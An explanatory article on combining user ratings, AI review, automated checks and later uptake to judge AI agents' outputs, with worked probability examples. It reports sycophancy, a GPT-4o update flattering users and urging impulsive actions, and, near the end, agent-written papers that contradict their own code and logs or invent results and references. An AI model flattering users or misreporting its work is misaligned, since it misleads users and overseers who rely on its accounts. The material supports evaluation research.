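# Combining user ratings, agent review, verification and later use to judge the output of AI agents

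## What the four kinds of evidence are and how evidence is weighed

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor, a search engine or a proof checker, and can complete long tasks with little supervision. It produces an output, such as a software patch, a mathematical proof, a report or a research paper, and someone then has to decide whether to rely on it. Experts don't have time to review most outputs in full, so people use partial evidence: whether users liked the output, whether another AI model approved it, whether it passed a program's checks, and whether anyone was still using it months later.

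### Why direct checking falls short

Software companies met the problem early. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per human-submitted change rose 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer rose 51%. It attributes more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

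The same is happening in research. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave ordinary coding agents a field and told them to make progress, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written 1,699 pages of drafts, plus notes they had not yet turned into drafts. The two researchers count 45 potential papers in the drafts and notes together and estimate that a full review would take them months. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Readers can check the rest only by reading the text, as far as their time allows.

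Readers who cannot check a claim tend to rely on other signs of quality. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) lists the usual ones: a paper's venue, author, institution, citations and general visibility. These may be better than nothing, but their value depends on how often bad papers have them too. The arithmetic further down is meant to show how much they help.

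### Correct, useful and important

"Quality" covers at least three properties. An output is correct if it does what it is claimed to do, as when a proof establishes its theorem or a patch produces the specified behavior. It is useful if someone can apply it to the problem they actually have. It is important if the problem was worth the effort. An output can easily have one of these properties and lack another.

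METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents (*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Maintainers decide which changes to merge, or accept, into a project. The patches addressed real issues from a benchmark that scores solutions by running tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so they were arguably correct but not useful as they stood. Others failed to fix the issue or broke something else, which were plain errors that the tests had missed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the figure is weak evidence about agents of late 2026. The distinction between passing and being worth merging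 remains, though. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library of economics proofs that the Lean compiler accepts in full, but its code is "bloated and messier" than a human project's would be. Its author doubts that human-curated libraries will accept it.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The system produced 212 candidate solutions. Human graders found 63 of them technically correct, but only 13 of those meaningfully addressed the intended problem, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that only five of the 13 problems the team counted as addressed had solutions that seemed new. For the other eight, the contribution was finding a solution that already existed in the literature.

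Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues run into all three kinds of failure. Of those surveyed, 27% see subtly incorrect code at least half the time, and 26% see changes that address something unimportant or unnecessary that often. In addition, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. A single "quality" score would not show which kind of failure had occurred.

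### The four signals

A signal is an observation that gives some evidence about quality. The four common kinds differ most in what they respond to and how long they take to arrive. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial product that uses several AI agents to look for bugs in a proposed code change, costs $15–25 and takes 20 minutes per review on average.

| Signal | Who or what produces it | What it responds to | Cost | When it arrives |
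|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rating | A person who received the output, through a thumb, a star score or a choice between two outputs | How good the output seems to that person | A click | Seconds to days |
| Agent review | Another AI model or agent | Faults that the reviewer can find by reading and probing | Cents to tens of dollars; $15–25 for Anthropic's code reviewer | Minutes |
| Programmatic verification | A program, such as a test suite or a proof checker | Whether the output meets conditions that someone wrote down exactly | Little per run; much more for writing the tests or the formal statement | Seconds for most tests, hours for a large proof |
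| Uptake | The people and agents who merge, keep, reuse or cite the output | Usefulness in practice, mixed with visibility and habit | Little to observe, but a bad output does its damage in the meantime | Days for merging, months for continued use, years for citations |

Programmatic verification is the strictest and most literal of the four kinds of evidence. Eigner and colleagues point out that a passing check certifies only what went through the checker. If an agent has translated a theorem into a slightly different formal statement, Lean will correctly accept a proof of that different statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira regard the Lean proofs as the strongest evidence in their collection, but add that they have not yet checked whether the formal statements match what the drafts claim. The time verification takes also varies enormously. Running a test suite on a small patch may take seconds.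 When OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, finding it took 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it took another 17.

Some systems in use already combine these kinds of evidence. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to every finding its review agents post, and uses the counts of users' votes to tune the reviewer. Meta's system for approving low-risk changes without a human, which Adams and colleagues describe, combines automated checks with an AI review of the change, except when the change follows a fixed rule that engineers approved in advance. For some changes, it also considers uptake. One of Meta's AI agents works from stored prompts, each written for a particular type of code change. Changes from a prompt can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, earlier changes from the same prompt caused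 no production incidents and engineers seldom reverted or rejected them.

### Random error and bias

All four signals are subject to random error and bias, which call for different remedies. Random error varies from one observation to the next and has no preferred direction, while bias shifts every observation the same way. Suppose that each star rating is the sum of the output's true quality, a bias that all raters share, and a random error particular to one rater. Averaging *n* independent ratings shrinks the typical random error in proportion to 1/√*n* but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If the typical random error is one star for a single rater, it is a tenth of a star for the average of a hundred. But if users in general give confident prose half a star too much, the average of a million ratings will still be half a star too high, even though it will look very precise.

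The study by METR has both noise and bias. To measure how noisy maintainers' decisions are, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Much of this disagreement with the earlier decisions is presumably due to chance and personal taste, although the maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated tools, which could have made them more cautious. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Reviewing more patches would shrink the standard error but wouldn't remove the gap, because the tests are biased as a measure of what maintainers will merge.

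### What one observation is worth

Doctors face the same difficulty with diagnostic tests, and their terms apply here too. A signal's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it marks as good, and its false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it marks as good. (Medical papers often give the specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Neither number means much without the other. A reviewer who approves everything has a sensitivity of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%, so their approval doesn't help distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

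What counts is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if the output is good than if it is bad. For a positive result, as *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it, this is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate:

LR(positive) = sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate

LR(negative) = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

A ratio of 1 means the observation carries no information. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the observation should change one's belief.

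Bayes' rule states by how much. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the output is good divided by the probability that it is bad. *Bayes at the Bedside* uses this form for a marker of disease activity in multiple sclerosis, and nothing in it is specific to medicine:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The odds before the observation come from the base rate, the share of such outputs that are good. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

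Suppose an agent submits a software patch. The patch is good if it fixes the problem it was supposed to fix and the project is better off for keeping it. All the figures in this example are invented. 40% of such patches are good, and the four signals behave as follows.

| Positive signal | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio if positive | Likelihood ratio if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
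| Positive user rating | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer's approval | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.13 | 0.25 |
| Passing the tests | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.17 | 0.07 |
| Still in use after 90 days | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.60 | 0.13 |

The user gives the patch a thumbs-up, and nothing else is known yet. Before the thumbs-up, the odds that the patch is good were 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.667. Multiplying them by 1.33 gives 0.889, and converting back to a probability gives 0.889 ÷ 1.889, or 0.47. The thumbs-up therefore raises the probability from 40% to 47%.

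Counting patches gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patches, 400 are good and 600 are bad. Users like 320 of the good ones and 360 of the bad ones. Of the 680 patches users like, 320, or 47%, are good.

This step is small because users give a thumbs-up to three in five bad patches as well as four in five good ones. A thumbs-down would be more informative, since its likelihood ratio of 0.50 would lower the probability that the patch is good from 40% to 25%.

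The base rate matters as much as the signal. The same thumbs-up would raise the probability that a patch is good to 13% if only 10% of the agent's patches were good, and to 84% if 80% were. Calculating this probability therefore requires both the rating's reliability and the base rate.

These percentages are also easy to misread because they can be shares of different groups of patches. METR's finding that about half of the test-passing patches would not be merged is a share of the patches that passed. A false-positive rate is a share of the bad patches, and it can be a very different number. In a smaller check in the same study, maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is reassuring, but it does not mean the tests have a sensitivity of 26 in 27, because the check started from the failed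 patches rather than the good ones. Converting one kind of figure into the other requires the base rate.

The formula also shows why people who build automated checkers care so much about strictness. If the tests in the example let through 5% of bad patches instead of 30%, the ratio for a pass would rise from 3.17 to 19. Raising the sensitivity from 0.95 to 1.00 instead would only increase it to 3.33. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) includes this preference in its definition of a good proof verifier, which should reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the share of valid proofs rejected below a small fixed tolerance. The tolerance matters because a failure is hard to interpret when the checker often rejects good work.

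A likelihood ratio measured on some of an AI agent's outputs may not hold for new ones. *Likelihood ratios* calls the ratio "immune" to the base rate, while *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a 2026 review of a test for a brain disorder, calls it largely independent. The more cautious wording seems right for AI agents, because a false-positive rate depends on what the bad outputs are like, and that changes as models change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of developers said they now see more subtly incorrect code than before AI-assisted authoring, and 26% said they see less. Interviewees described changes that passed their tests but did harm elsewhere in the product. If such failures make up a growing share of bad patches, the ratio for passing the tests moves towards 1 even if the tests stay the same.

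Multiplying the ratios for several signals is valid only if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that among good patches alone, and among bad patches alone, one signal's errors don't help predict another's. Such signals can still agree most of the time, since good patches tend to do well on all of them. In the example, 60% of bad patches get a positive rating and 40% get the reviewer's approval. Under conditional independence, 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%, get both. If a persuasive description wins over both the user and the reviewer, the share could be as high as 40%, and the two signals together would be much weaker evidence than the multiplied ratios would imply.

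## User ratings: what they measure and how they mislead

The simplest user rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a finished answer, which the user can click or ignore. A star score allows finer distinctions, but it depends on how generous the rater is. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared users' explicit scores with scores inferred from interviews with them. Users were much more lenient in their explicit scores, and the two sets of scores correlated only weakly.

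Votes between two outputs avoid the problem of leniency, since the rater only has to say which one is better. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known public site of this kind. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before the site reveals which models they were. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar system that places the comparisons inside ordinary chats. However, a vote doesn't show whether either output was good enough to use, because the rater may be choosing the better of two wrong answers.

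Most research on ratings concerns chatbot answers, which people can read in a minute or two. A user who receives a large patch or a long report sees a smaller share of what matters, so the biases described below are presumably at least as strong in ratings of agents' work.

### From votes to scores

Counting each system's wins would be unfair to those that mostly met strong opponents. Leaderboards therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every system a strength, β, and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters:

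P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The natural logarithm of A's odds of beating B equals β_A − β_B, the difference between their strengths. LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, explains in *Does style matter?* (2024) that a logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once.

Suppose 1,000 users compare systems A and B, and A wins 640 times. A's odds of winning are 640 ÷ 360, or 1.78, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.58, so A's strength is 0.58 higher than B's. Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, which makes A's lead 100 points, with a standard error of about 11. If B beats a third system, C, at odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C at odds of 3.56 to 1, or 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

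*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists what has to be true for such predictions to work. The votes must be an unbiased sample, preferences must be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and a chain of comparisons must connect every pair of systems. The score also describes a system's average appeal, so it provides only a base rate for judging any one patch or report.

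### What only the user knows

A rating comes from the person whose problem the output was supposed to solve, and that person knows things nobody else does. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the original user 68% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement surely comes from careless voting, but some may come from experts not knowing what the user wanted.

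In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) looked at complaints that users had typed in real conversations. They had an AI model sort the complaints by whether each would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% did. The rest were more like their example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, which a reviewer who saw only the original request could not have known.

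The three researchers then took 1,000 complaints of the general kind and asked AI models to revise the faulty answers, with and without seeing the complaint. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. They also asked an AI judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of those cases for the stronger model and 54% for the smaller one, which suggests that an AI judge is a poor substitute for the user here.

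The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because another AI model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.81 when Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead planted known errors in good answers. Feedback still helped, raising the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the stronger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. These results all concern written complaints, which contain far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

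### Who takes the trouble to rate

Very few users leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Such a low rate would do little harm if the rated turns were a random sample, but dissatisfied users may have more reason to click than satisfied ones, which would cause non-response bias.

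Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are good. Users are satisfied if their output is good and dissatisfied otherwise, and any ratings they leave are honest. But only 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 10% of dissatisfied users.

| | Outputs | Share of users who rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good output, satisfied user | 800 | 2% | 16 positive |
| Bad output, dissatisfied user | 200 | 10% | 20 negative |

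Of the 36 ratings, 16 are positive, so an agent whose work is good 80% of the time gets 44% positive ratings. In terms of odds:

odds of a positive rating = odds of a good output × (response rate of satisfied users ÷ response rate of dissatisfied users)

Here that is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to 44%. As with any bias, collecting more ratings would not change the result.

Non-response can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent's work is good 90% of the time, but its users are busier and quicker to complain. Only 1% of satisfied users rate its work, while 20% of dissatisfied users do. Per 1,000 outputs, it gets 9 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, or 31% positive, and looks worse than the first agent. The averages mislead even though every individual rating in these examples is accurate.

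The response rates here are invented, and Nam and colleagues do not give separate rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. They found that about 7% of the developers' turns were follow-up messages with a negative tone and about 1% were follow-up messages with a positive tone. This fits with people complaining more readily than they praise, but it doesn't prove it, because a complaint may get the developer a better answer and a thank-you usually won't.

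### Length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analyzed, length had a clearly positive effect, though the effect was less than half as strong for simple factual questions. A longer answer may be better because it says more, so it is hard to tell how much of a system's score comes from content and how much from presentation.

In August 2024 LMSYS introduced a method called style control. It adds measurable style features to the Bradley-Terry regression, so that each feature gets a coefficient of its own, γ:

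log odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression then estimates the strengths and the style effects together, and the strengths show roughly how the systems would rank if their answers had the same style.

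Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so one extra unit on the rescaled length measure would turn an even match into a 56% chance of winning. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all 0.031 or less once length was in the regression. Some rankings changed a lot. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are long out of date, but operators still use the method and have extended it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

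Style control can also overcorrect. If better systems write longer answers because they explain their reasoning, the regression may attribute some of that real quality to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and says it hopes to run randomized trials. A trial that varied an answer's length and layout while keeping its content fixed would provide much better evidence than a regression on the answers systems gave on their own.

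### Flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

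OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so they remain one suspected cause among several.

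The checks before release also relied on users' approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old one. Users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it relied on the users' response and released the model. The training and the testing shared a bias. If people give thumbs-up to flattery, training on thumbs produces more flattery, and testing with thumbs makes the result look like an improvement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

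Later experiments measured how people rate flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with an AI model that either took their side or did not. Those with the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. An experiment with made-up conflicts found the same 9% difference in rated quality. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and again found that people preferred the sycophantic answers.

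An average difference of 9% can grow when people choose between assistants. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

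Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy directly. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, each with different instructions, and first tested how well each version stuck to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly pushed back. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. The table gives average satisfaction for the versions that stood out.

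| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.41 |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | Not significantly different from the version with no instructions |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings. The other two differed widely in accuracy under pressure (59.6% and 8.7%) but not significantly in user satisfaction, which is at least as worrying. All the versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions with nobody pushing back. In a separate study, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either.

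Naveed and Fain did not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. Still, ranking the versions by satisfaction alone would have put the most reliable one last.

### Errors the rater doesn't notice

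Users can only mark down the mistakes they see. Citations make an answer look well supported, and checking them takes work. Miroyan and colleagues found that users preferred answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, they then used an AI model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with user preference almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. In an otherwise even match, one more unit of either kind would give an answer about a 57% chance of winning.

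This is a correlation, and voters may have liked answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. The pattern may also depend on the audience, as readers of scientific papers may be harder to impress with a long list of references. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyzed votes from SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, and found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while more diverse citations raised its chances by 1.8 points.

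Users also tend to rate output before they know its results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and described users who accepted drafts of personal messages with replies like "perfect". In another group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Such cases were rare, but the method could find them only when the user returned to the same conversation and said so. Similarly, a developer may like a patch and discover days later that it broke something.

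### Picking the best of many scores

Besides the biases of raters, leaderboards add one that comes from the companies they rank, which can choose what to publish. On Chatbot Arena, companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues collected comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and identified 27 anonymous variants that Meta had tested there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

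Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because the highest score probably includes some lucky random error. If 27 identical variants each have a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

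Arena, as the site's operator now calls itself, replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best score. The dispute over the size of the effect is more useful. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

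A rough calculation supports Arena here. With 3,000 votes in even matches, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. But real variants are not identical, and a company that tests 27 of them will tend to find the one that voters like most. Arena considers this a good thing because it helps companies identify their best models, but that is true only to the extent that votes reflect quality. If voters also reward length and flattery, testing more variants makes a company more likely to find one that scores well for those reasons. Arena said that when a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes correct for luck in the earlier scores, but they don't correct for a preference for length or flattery, because the new voters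 have the same tastes.

Companies can also train on the votes and questions they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so it is weak evidence of how people vote. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work for Cohere, which has models on it.

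### When the voters are agents

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the agents both write the posts and vote on them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts collected over 40 days. Of these, 53.9% had no upvotes and 99.1% had no downvotes. Downvotes came to 0.6% of the number of upvotes, while on Reddit, whose voting system Moltbook copied, they typically make up 10–20% of votes. An even larger share of comments, 97.3%, had no upvotes.

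The agents' instructions seem to explain the missing votes. Most of the agents ran on software that fetched a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carried it out. The checklist included commenting but, at first, not voting. Moltbook's general guidance told agents to upvote good posts, but they ignored it until upvoting became an explicit step on the checklist. A missing vote therefore reflects the agent's instructions more than the quality of the post.

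Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's length and links hardly predict its upvotes (length has a correlation of 0.06), and they conclude that the votes carry no signal. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because length and links don't measure quality, and the researchers had no independent measure of which posts were good. The number of comments did correlate with upvotes, at 0.32, probably because popular posts are shown to more agents. The data do show that an agent's vote can't be read like a person's. An agent that doesn't vote may have no instruction to do so, rather than being indifferent or busy as a person might be.

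### Correcting the ratings

If the response rates are known, weighting each rating by the inverse of the chance of receiving it corrects non-response bias. In the example of 1,000 outputs, each positive rating stands for 50 satisfied users and each negative one for 10 dissatisfied users. The 16 positive and 20 negative ratings then become 800 and 200, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 80%.

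The response rates are usually unknown. If dissatisfied users are between one and ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users, then 44% positive ratings could mean that anywhere from 44% to 89% of outputs are good. The company could ask a random sample of users for a rating and follow up with those who don't respond. It could also audit a random sample of outputs, which a later section explains.

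Survey researchers often use raking, which reweights respondents to match the whole population on known characteristics such as region or age. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes applying raking to voluntary product surveys. It helps when one group of users is both happier and more likely to respond. But the satisfied and dissatisfied users in the example could be alike in age and region, in which case raking would leave the 44% unchanged.

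Another approach is to infer satisfaction from what users already write. The method that Nam and colleagues tested found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, over 13 times the share with a thumbs up or down, and its labels matched human judgements 75% of the time. It produces more data but doesn't remove the skew towards complaints. Complaints are also easy to misread. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* reports that many highly satisfied users left negative comments in the product surveys, presumably because they hoped someone would fix the problem.

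Expert raters can catch errors that ordinary users miss, but they know less about what the user wanted. They may also have interests of their own, as authors do when they rate an AI review of their paper. The GPT-4o episode is modest evidence for using expert raters, because OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong when users' ratings looked fine, though they didn't identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when user metrics look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

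Those tests matter because giving some users' ratings more weight is unlikely to remove the preference for sycophantic answers. Cheng and colleagues found that this preference persisted after they controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI, so there may be no group of users who are immune to it. Evaluators have to measure accuracy separately, as Naveed and Fain did when they challenged correct answers and counted how many the AI kept.

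## Review by another AI agent

Another AI agent can catch some errors that users miss. It can read every page of an output, run the code and look up the sources. The value of its comments and scores depends heavily on what it can see and what it does before it answers.

### What happens during a review

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026), read each paper as both a PDF and text. In five steps, each with its own instructions, it looked for problems in the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code for the evaluation and correctness steps, and search the web for earlier work for the significance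 step. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

To test whether the extra steps helped, Biswas and colleagues had an AI model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, then counted how many the reviews mentioned. A single request for a review caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. The final reviews left out some errors that the system had found. The step devoted to significance found 53% of the errors about significance, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

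Instructions can affect how many errors an AI reviewer finds, even when the model and its tools stay the same. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. One of the reviewers they tested was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it only read each paper and replied, and it found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Given detailed instructions, it wrote 21 Python scripts to check numbers and equations and found 61%.

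Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, always retrieves cited papers and caught 47%. The two systems did about equally well on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already been trained on much of that literature.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs that each gave nine financial figures, with a limit on how many it could look up in the companies' filings. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The reviewer also checked less when told that the error rate was only 3%. It made seven fewer lookups on average, and the share of errors it missed rose by 17.5 percentage points, even though it had been instructed to treat claims about past performance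 as unverified.

### Reading the account and inspecting the artifacts

A paper by an AI agent is the agent's own account of its work. The code, logs and data behind it, here called the artifacts, show what the agent actually did, but many AI reviewers never see them.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of review on 117 papers written by AI agents. Its test environment, ResearchArena, gave a coding agent a computer science topic and only short guidelines, and asked it to find an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code with K2.5 each made three attempts at each of 13 topics. The papers cost about $9 each.

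Every paper then went through three assessments:

- The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI system, read the manuscript alone and scored it from 0 to 10, on the scale used by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.
- The three coding agents each reviewed every paper on the same scale, with read-only access to the code and logs. They compared the reported results with the artifacts and looked up the references online.
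- Two of the researchers jointly inspected each paper, its artifacts and its AI reviews. They concentrated on matters they could settle objectively, such as whether a reported number matched the results file.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with the artifacts | Fall | Papers that contradict their artifacts | Papers with fake or incorrect references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
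| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 0.86 | 77% | 72% |

On the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked competitive. Their score of 5.45 fell between the averages the same reviewer gave to papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 (5.59) and papers it had rejected (5.34). But the artifacts showed that some papers reported numbers that didn't match the logs, or described components that the code didn't contain. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

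Access to the artifacts also reduced Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09. Codex's papers were more modest than Claude Code's, and many were small pilot studies, but they were far more likely to describe what Codex had actually done.

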